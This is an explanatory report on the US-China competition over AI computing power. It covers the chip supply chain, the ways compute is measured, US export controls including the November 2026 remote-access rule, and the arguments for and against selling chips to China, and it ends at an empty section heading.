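# The contest between the United States and China over AI computing power and advanced chips

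## What AI computing power is made of and who makes it

The United States and China are competing to build and control compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models. Nearly all of it comes from specialized chips, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centers that power, cool and connect them. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organization Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, an estimate based on company accounts and industry reports. Buyers wanted more chips than they got. Making the chips involves a long chain of firms in several countries, and at a few stages a single firm supplies nearly the whole industry.

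### Training and inference

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and rules for combining them with the user's input. Training sets the parameters. Chips run examples through the model, measure the error in its output, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce that error, repeating the process for weeks or months. Inference is using the finished model to answer a question, write code, or work through a long task. Both consist mainly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and AI chips are fast at this because they do thousands of multiplications at once. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were developed from the chips that draw video games.

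Large AI models need many chips for both training and inference. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the AI policy think tank IAPS, OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, its 2023 model, on 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. A single chip would need about 6,000 years to do a job that keeps 25,000 chips busy for three months. The chips divide the work and exchange results at every step, so slow links between them leave them all idle. Inference takes multiple chips because a large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory. A model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills a terabyte, while Nvidia's H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so it takes thirteen H100s just to hold the model.

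Companies seldom disclose how they divide their compute between the two uses. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had to disclose more than most when it filed to sell shares. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at most 27% of that went to serving customers. Most of the rest went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. A country's compute therefore limits both what its companies can develop and how many people they can serve.

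### From design to packaged chip

To design a chip, engineers turn a list of requirements into an abstract model of the circuit, and specialized software turns that model into a physical layout, a job that takes a year or longer for a leading AI chip. American companies dominate chip design. Nvidia accounted for 65.5% of the computing power that the five largest designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google had about 22%, AMD and Amazon about 5% each, and Huawei, the only Chinese firm among them, about 3%.

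A company as rich as Google can replace Nvidia more easily than Nvidia's market share suggests. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and has them made in volume. About 800,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Most buyers have a harder time leaving Nvidia, even though rival hardware has improved. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, compared the best chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel year by year and found that Nvidia's advantage was narrowing, but not enough to force a major shift in the market. Software is a large part of why customers stay. Developers have written AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, since 2007, and moving those programs to another firm's chips takes time and introduces bugs.

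The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The foundry coats a disc of silicon, the wafer, with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, and etches away whatever the pattern leaves exposed. It repeats this layer by layer, in hundreds of steps, until each chip has billions of transistors. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only ASML, a company in the Netherlands, makes the 165-ton machines that do it.

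Nobody can currently replace ASML. A foundry without EUV can use older machines beyond what they were designed for, but more of its chips are faulty. In mid-2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman) cited reports that fewer than half of the chips from SMIC, China's leading foundry, worked on a process where TSMC managed 90%.

TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, is the other firm without a substitute. It makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, including those of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, mostly in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own. Huawei is the exception among the large designers. American rules cut it off from TSMC, so it now relies on SMIC. TSMC is building plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but chip factories take years to build. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) calls chip production a binding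 constraint on how fast anyone can add computing power.

A war or blockade around Taiwan would hurt both countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes a study that found China's economy 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as America's. But the study traced chips of every kind through the whole economy. For AI chips, the United States depends more on Taiwan than China does, because it buys most of what TSMC makes, while Huawei already has to manage without TSMC.

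An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which store the model's parameters and feed them to the processor at high speed. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron make most of this memory, and China's main memory maker, CXMT, is trying to join them. All three leading suppliers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that observers expect the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. The four big American chip designers raised their spending on chip components from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. By the end of 2025, memory made up two-thirds of an AI chip's component costs.

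Packaging joins the processor to its memory. TSMC's method, known as CoWoS, sets the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin slice of silicon full of very short wires, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four American designers took nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC then expanded that capacity, and memory became the bottleneck. Processor production has been less of a problem so far. AI chips used only about 11% of the world's most advanced wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025, so their designers could outbid phone makers for more. This is getting harder as new chips such as Nvidia's Rubin move to TSMC's newer and more crowded production lines.

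China also has leverage earlier in the supply chain. It supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy and has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Even the 5% share matters, because lacking a single chemical is enough to stop a factory.

### From server to power station

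Assemblers mount the packaged chips on circuit boards and build the boards into servers, the machines that fill a data center. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of this work for American buyers. The work takes skill, particularly in cooling, but many firms can do it and buyers can switch between them. China is strong in electronics assembly generally. Jiang (2026) reported from customs figures, in *Global AI boom sees China’s chip exports nearly double in first half*, that China's exports of computers and computer parts passed $138 billion in the first half of 2026, up more than 41% on a year earlier. That category includes laptops as well as AI servers.

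The largest AI data center had the computing power of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and of 300,000 by June 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled about every seven months. American companies own the largest sites, currently led by SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, filled with its own Ascend chips, has an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The gap is mostly due to chips, since either country can put up the building. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

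The last input is electricity. A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. By late 2025 the world's AI data centers had reached tens of gigawatts of power capacity, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. No foreign supplier controls electricity the way ASML controls lithography, and a country can generate it from gas, coal, nuclear or solar power. But power plants and grid connections can take longer to build than the data center itself. China seems to be better placed here. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a survey for a trading-news site and not a strong source, lists electricity as one of the areas where China is catching up fastest.

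### Three ways of counting

The number of chips is a poor measure of computing power because a new chip may do many times the work of an old one. Analysts therefore convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. They take the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divide it by the same figure for Nvidia's H100, and multiply by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of Google's TPU v7, which performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Analysts use the H100 as the unit because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

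American export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to represent a value. Halving it makes the arithmetic less precise but roughly doubles the speed, so a chip's TPP stays about the same whichever precision its designer quotes. GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026* repeats the H100 data sheet's figure of 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, where "dense" means that the chip skips no zeros to save work. That gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits the chip performs 989 trillion operations per second, which gives 989 × 16 = 15,824, with the difference due to rounding. An H100-equivalent is therefore worth roughly 15,800 TPP.

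The speeds and memory figures in this table come from Blablová and Rahman; the TPP and H100-equivalents follow from them by arithmetic.

| Chip | Year | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 15,800 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 2022 | 376 | 6,000 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 2.3 | 8.0 |
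| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 752 | 12,000 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

Gigawatts measure the size of a data center by the electricity it can draw. The measure is popular because builders announce it and satellites can help check it. A site needs roughly twice the power its chips draw, because cooling, networking and other equipment also use electricity. An H100 draws 700 watts, so one gigawatt can run about 700,000 of them. It can run only about 500,000 B200s, which draw more power each, but those provide as much computing power as more than 1.1 million H100s. One gigawatt site can therefore have over 50% more computing power than another, and the gap widens with each generation of chips.

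All three measures leave out a good deal, including memory bandwidth, the speed at which stored numbers reach the processor. Bandwidth matters most in inference, where a chip must fetch billions of parameters but does fairly little arithmetic on each. Processor speed has been growing faster than memory bandwidth for years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-center chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory bandwidth took more than three years to double.

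Epoch AI has tried to correct for this with an index that models how many requests a chip can serve at once in long, agent-style tasks, accounting for memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed. On that index, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips equals eight H200s, according to iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), though its raw 8-bit speed is only about two and a half times as high. But the index ignores software. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, China's Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half of the predicted throughput.

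Links between chips matter because the slowest exchange of data limits the speed of a large job. As of mid-2025, Huawei's linking system carried less than half as much data as Nvidia's. Huawei also trails in software. Its counterpart to CUDA, called CANN, dates from 2019, and developers complain of bugs, crashes and thin documentation. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, tested the Ascend 910C and got about 60% of an H100's performance from it, compared with the 76% expected based on its specifications.

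Whether a country can make up for weaker chips with more of them is disputed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that AI work is so easy to split up that China could use four or ten times as many chips. *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, an essay in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, disagrees, comparing two imaginary countries that each own 2 million H100-equivalents. One has about 1.55 million chips, with 300,000 of the best grouped in a few sites. The other has about 7 million, most of them old or slow. The essay concludes that the second country could not train the next generation of models however many chips it added. That conclusion is too strong, since Blablová and Rahman looked at real Chinese hardware and judge that large training runs on it are harder and more expensive but not impossible. It is safer to assume that weaker chips raise the cost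 of training. Still, two countries with the same total can have very unequal capabilities, and H100-equivalents will tend to overstate those of the country with weaker chips.

### How much there is, and where

*The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) put the world's tracked stock of AI computing power at 21.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 2.5 million in early 2024. Nobody has an exact count, since chip companies do not consistently publish their sales. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power chip designers ship each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, reaching around 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If shipments kept growing at that rate, the stock would have reached roughly 34 million by the middle of 2026. This rough estimate agrees with *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li), which puts growth in the world's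 raw 8-bit capacity at 2.6 times over the year to mid-2026.

In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and estimates of domestic production to calculate that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share rose from 60% to 63% a year between 2022 and 2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that restates the same data. China's share of the number of chips over the whole period was 18%, nearly twice its share of computing power, because its chips are weaker on average. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses a separate Epoch AI database of chip ownership to calculate China's share in gigawatts, which is around 11%.

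These shares describe where chips are or who owns them, but not who uses them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can often rent AI supercomputers over a network from another country. A Chinese company can therefore train a model on chips in Malaysia. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but they run some of it abroad and rent much of it out. China's own stock is even harder to measure because smuggling and renting are poorly recorded. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates it at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but warns that the true figure could differ substantially.

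The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has revised the rules several times. In response, the Chinese government subsidizes its country's chipmakers and urges Chinese companies to buy from them. People who agree on nearly all of these numbers still disagree about what either government should do next.

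## The case for denying China advanced chips

The strictest proposed policy is to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China for as long as possible. Its advocates include Anthropic; the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank; David Feith of the Hudson Institute; and John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman. They would do this through export controls, which require a government license before certain goods or technologies go to a foreign country or company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. BIS has tightened them several times since 2022, often because Chinese buyers could get around the previous version. In November 2026 it extended them to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

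### The argument

Authoritarian rulers have always needed many people to carry out surveillance and repression. Anthropic argues in *2028* (2026) that AI could free them from that need. The company also expects AI to change the military balance quickly. Its Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, can find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first use of it.

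The next premise is that computing power is harder for China to replace than anything else AI requires. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a Senate committee, grants that China has excellent engineers, plenty of energy and a government willing to spend, but says it lacks chips. He cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that Huawei would make only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States, and notes that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have complained of the shortage. Washington can also restrict China's access to chips, which it can't do with Chinese talent. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

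Anthropic argues that a shortage of chips also makes it harder to find better algorithms that might make up for the shortage, because researchers find them by running experiments that use chips. On this view, a company with more computing power also makes more discoveries, and its advantage grows as AI models take over more of the research.

Advocates also assume that a chip withheld from China goes to someone else. Because AI chips are scarce, blocking a sale to China leaves more for other customers, most of them American, whereas in most industries it would only lose the seller revenue. The US government has accepted some of this reasoning even while loosening its rules. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened a path for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, but set conditions to protect the supply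 of American buyers. The assumption would fail if chipmakers had spare capacity. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restricting sales, since it buys huge amounts of computing power and competes with the Chinese companies that would go without.

Anthropic concludes from these premises that the United States can still widen its lead. In May 2026 it estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It said the gap was narrow partly because of Chinese talent, but also because of smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). If the United States and its allies stopped all three, Anthropic thinks they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It presents that range as a judgment and gives no calculation.

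A longer lead would have military uses, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants it for safety. When two rivals are evenly matched, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Amodei told ChinaTalk that supporting export controls and worrying about a race "aren't really opposed", because he most fears a race between equals. Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026) reports that he said at Davos in January 2026 that the United States could not slow down while adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace.

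By September, Amodei wanted AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could catch up, as he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). To keep China from taking the lead in the meantime, he asked Washington to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, meaning the renting of computing power over a network. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

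These aims are hard to combine because the lead that Anthropic hopes for is about as long as the delay that Amodei wants. If the United States gained 18 months on China and then slowed down by 18 months, it would be safer from accidents but would have no lead left. A lead over China also would not stop American companies from racing one another, so Amodei's plan requires them to agree on common limits, some of which would need government support because of legal obstacles.

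### The controls of 2022 to 2025

The policy predates the current AI boom. Since 2019 the US government has worked with the Dutch government to keep ASML's EUV machines out of China, an effort Feith considers the clearest success of any control so far.

BIS released its first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. They required a license to send China the most powerful chips or computers containing them. Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* explains that they also restricted supplies to Chinese factories that make advanced chips and barred Americans anywhere from helping those factories. BIS also claimed authority over many foreign products because they were made with American technology, software or equipment. This principle, the foreign direct product rule, lets BIS restrict which customers a Taiwanese foundry can serve.

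The 2022 limit on chips covered only those that both computed very fast and exchanged data with other chips very fast. A designer could slow the links between chips and still sell an equally powerful processor, as Nvidia did with the H800, a version of the H100 for China.

BIS closed that gap in October 2023. It dropped the link-speed test and kept the limit on computing performance, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). It also added a limit on performance density, or computing performance relative to chip area, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips into the equivalent of a forbidden one. Chips slightly below the limits could still require advance notice to BIS.

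The 2023 rules also stopped Chinese companies from avoiding the controls by ordering through foreign branches, because BIS now looked at where a buyer's ultimate parent had its headquarters. To catch goods routed through third countries, BIS extended license requirements to 43 countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* reports. It also restricted more kinds of chipmaking equipment, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch rules.

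None of this stopped China from making its own chips with foreign parts and machines. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted high-bandwidth memory and added 140 companies, most of them Chinese, to the Entity List, its register of foreign firms that need a license to receive American goods. It also claimed authority over more foreign-made chipmaking equipment, as Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* describes.

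Feith thinks the controls on chipmaking machines still fall short, and that they may matter more than the controls on chips. Finished chips give China computing power now, but it can use the machines to make more chips for years. China still buys large amounts of equipment from Japanese and Dutch suppliers, and from American companies that ship from plants abroad. Feith supports the MATCH Act, a bill that would press allies to adopt the American restrictions. If they refused, the United States would apply the restrictions itself, using its authority over foreign goods made with American technology.

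In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to control where AI chips went around the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule, required licenses worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers, listed in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Eighteen close allies faced few limits. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect refusals. Every other country, including India, Israel and Malaysia, had a quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also restricted exports of the parameters of the most advanced closed models.

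Allies and American companies objected that the AI Diffusion Rule would weaken American competitiveness, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025). In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

That decision seems to have accidentally opened a new gap. The Diffusion Rule had absorbed the 2023 restriction on foreign branches of Chinese companies, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, it was unclear whether the restriction still applied. Feith believes that Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia used this gap to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which President Trump had said China should not have. On May 31, 2026, BIS stated that the restriction still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5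 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But BIS let data centers keep using chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies could still rent access to advanced chips they could not buy. One could apparently use thousands of H100s in Malaysia, for example. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, because nothing crossed a border. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this history. In May 2025 BIS warned suppliers about data centers that trained models for Chinese companies, but only because the models might serve weapons programs or military intelligence.

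BIS released a rule against this on November 16, 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the agency is still collecting comments. It took effect on November 19, when the government published it in the Federal Register, and its deadlines run from that date. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed it. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

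The main provision requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center outside the United States if the supplier knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China, Macau or the 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. At 15,832 TPP each, 758 H100s exceed the limit. So do four of Nvidia's current GB300 racks, which hold 72 chips each, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The limit is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer import each year without a license.

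Several provisions make it hard to stay under the limit on paper while exceeding it in practice. BIS looks at the customer's ultimate parent, so a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba counts as Chinese. It adds up the computing power of connected data centers that work as one. It also counts computing power that reaches a Chinese company through an intermediary. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), this includes power that a non-Chinese customer uses to train models for a Chinese company.

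Chip suppliers must find out who their customers' customers are. When the customer is a data center, BIS expects the supplier to obtain the data center's own checks on its clients, including who owns or controls them. If the data center will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. The duty continues after delivery. A data center that installs chips for a local bank and later leases them to a Chinese company above the limit needs a license for the change. Data centers that already had such leases when the rule took effect have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain one.

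The rule makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to rank, filter or suggest products and content. Chips used only for these systems don't need a license under the new limit, provided someone reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content do not qualify.

The rule also addresses smuggling and manufacturing. Advanced chips now need a license to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report shipments every month. Holland & Knight adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an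 exception for preapproved companies.

The new rule's manufacturing provisions concern foundries abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s earlier *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required a foundry to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless the foundry itself or an approved packaging company certified the chip's characteristics. In principle, a Chinese company could therefore design an AI chip and have TSMC make it without an American license. The new rule removes or narrows this route for designers from China, the five added countries and many others, who now generally need approval from BIS. TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites.

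### How the rule applies to a data center in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company leases 10,000 H100s to Alibaba from its data center in Johor, the state with most of the known overseas sites that have Chinese tenants. Those chips total 158 million TPP, 13 times the limit. The company has until February 17, 2027, to get a license for the lease. If it wants more chips, its supplier needs a license both because of the tenant and because the chips are going to Malaysia.

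If Alibaba uses more than half of the site's computing power, the supplier may already have broken the law. BIS now says that its 2023 rule always covered shipments made for a Chinese company that would be the main remote user, and that violators should report themselves. Many suppliers had understood the rule differently, and BIS's earlier advice gave them reason to.

The operator can't count on approval. BIS will decide case by case, and ChinaTalk notes that it has named no criteria. When ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put H200s in their own data centers in Southeast Asia, BIS returned every application without acting on it. Small changes to the example can alter the result:

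| Change to the example | Result |
|---|---|
| Alibaba signs the lease through a subsidiary in Singapore | License required, because the ultimate parent is Chinese |
| The operator divides the chips between two sites that work as one | License required, because BIS adds the sites together |
| The operator is American | License still required for the lease and, because of the tenant, for new chips; only the separate requirement for chips entering Malaysia falls away, if the supplier reports the shipments |
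| Alibaba rents only 700 H100s, a small part of a large site with no other Chinese tenants | No license for the lease, but new chips still need one to enter Malaysia |
| ByteDance rents the chips and uses them only to choose which videos users see | The new limit does not apply, after a report to BIS |
| ByteDance also trains a video generator on them | License required |
| The data center is in Virginia | Outside the rule |

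### Objections

Many of the complaints concern the burden on friendly countries. Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries must now wait for American permission to import chips that their neighbors can buy freely. Chip designers in Israel cannot qualify for the easier of the two kinds of approval, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those without the harder one. BIS processes licenses slowly, and it expects about a hundred more applications a year.

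Supporters can reply that the new rule is much narrower than the Diffusion Rule, which required licenses worldwide. BIS will also consider how well each of the five countries controls its own exports and cooperates on enforcement, so their governments have some influence over the outcome. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). But the Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, and allies may resent that even if they share the department's aims.

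Some supporters of the rule worry that the exception for recommender systems is too broad. The company behind the two largest Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from a single customer with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. Recommending videos is ByteDance's core business, but the same chips can train a language model. Chris McGuire, who has written on Chinese chips for the Council on Foreign Relations, warned that a generous reading could create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". The definition is strict, covering only systems that do nothing but rank, filter or suggest. BIS has the harder task of checking what a tenant runs on thousands of rented chips.

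The omission of data centers inside the United States is harder to defend. An export rule does not cover a chip that Nvidia sends to a site in Virginia, because the chip never leaves the country, even if a Chinese company then rents it. The company gets the same computing power there as it would in Johor, though American officials could inspect or shut down the Virginia site more easily. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify the point, but until it does, the rule gives Chinese companies a reason to rent in America.

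WilmerHale raises a more basic doubt about whether BIS has the legal authority for all of this. Congress gave BIS power over exports, and BIS used to say that renting out computing power wasn't an export. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reports that BIS now calls the rule a "logical extension" of existing controls. That is plausible for new shipments of chips, which are exports, but less convincing when a Malaysian company rents chips it already owns to a new customer.

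Enforcement is uncertain for political reasons too. The Commerce Department did not write the rule it must now enforce, and critics accuse its secretary, Howard Lutnick, of stalling action against smuggling. ChinaTalk thinks the rule could considerably slow the growth of China's computing power but doubts that the department will use it fully.

A broader objection to every control since 2022 is that cutting China off drives it to build its own chip industry. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, and Anthropic replies that Beijing's big chip programs began years before the restrictions. Both points show that China would have sought self-sufficiency anyway, but the controls may still have made it try harder, and made Chinese companies more willing to buy from Huawei when they would have preferred Nvidia.

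Congress could settle the question of legal authority. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled goods as well as their export, so it should allow BIS to cover data centers in the United States. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a companion bill. The act had not become law when BIS released its own rule. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

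## The case for selling American chips to China

Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia still need chips, and many will turn to Huawei. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, conclude that the United States should keep selling chips to China, though not the newest ones. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, have defended the same policy.

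Supporters of chip sales mainly want to keep China dependent on American technology. Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to it. Sacks has argued that if Huawei had the whole Chinese market, it could grow there and then compete with Nvidia everywhere else. Huang spent months lobbying with a similar argument, that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese rivals, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

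Sales to China would also help pay for American research. In late 2025 Huang put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of an earnings call. This part of the argument has weakened since. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, and only about 2% of it came from licensed sales to China. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, three times its operating expenses, so low sales to China are hardly limiting its research.

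Both men had money at stake. Huang owned more than 3% of Nvidia. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks, a venture capitalist, still held stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI, though his spokesperson denied any conflict of interest. The argument for sales could still be right, as could Anthropic's argument against them, which also suits its business.

### How CUDA might keep customers

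Most AI developers use a framework such as PyTorch rather than writing instructions for a chip directly. The framework passes each operation to a library of ready-made routines. Nvidia writes these libraries for CUDA, its programming platform, and tunes them for each new chip. Developers who need more speed write their own routines in CUDA, often to suit the memory of a particular chip.

A developer who moves to Huawei chips can keep most of the PyTorch code. But every library routine needs a Huawei counterpart, and engineers have to rewrite the custom ones. They must then check that the model still trains correctly, because small numerical differences can spoil a run that lasts for weeks. The teams that stay with CUDA keep publishing code and fixing bugs, which makes CUDA more useful to its other users.

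Supporters of sales fear that the same process could work for Huawei. If Chinese developers had to use its chips, they would find the faults in its software and write the missing libraries, and companies in other countries could switch to Huawei more easily. Huang often says that about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, so they could do a lot of this work.

Some evidence suggests that switching away from Nvidia is hard. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports that DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips and went back to Nvidia's. Those failures may have been due as much to unreliable hardware as to software. DeepSeek does use Huawei's chips for inference, where lock-in seems weaker. Google trains on its own chips, so a company with enough good engineers can do without CUDA.

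Lock-in also depends on steady supply, and Washington changed its policy on chip sales to China three times in 2025. A company that could lose access to Nvidia's chips at any time has good reason to prepare to use Huawei's, however much its engineers prefer CUDA.

### Selling complete systems to other countries

The Trump administration applies the same reasoning to the rest of the world. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order to promote exports of American AI packages that combine chips, cloud services, models and applications. A country that bought such a package would depend on American suppliers for years and have less reason to buy from Huawei.

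The United Arab Emirates is the best-known example. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts. G42, an Emirati company, is building it, and American companies are to run much of the computing. G42 had already agreed to remove Huawei equipment so that it could work with Microsoft, and supporters hope to gain similar influence elsewhere.

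In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of tens of thousands of advanced chips, worth an estimated $1 billion, to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The $1 billion estimate comes from a letter by two Democrats, Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, quoted in Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*. They objected to both countries' human rights records and close relations with China. Still, selling to the Emirates is easier to defend than selling to China. The Emirates are not a military rival, so the main danger is that China obtains or rents the chips, and Washington can set conditions to guard against that.

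### The H20 and H200 decisions

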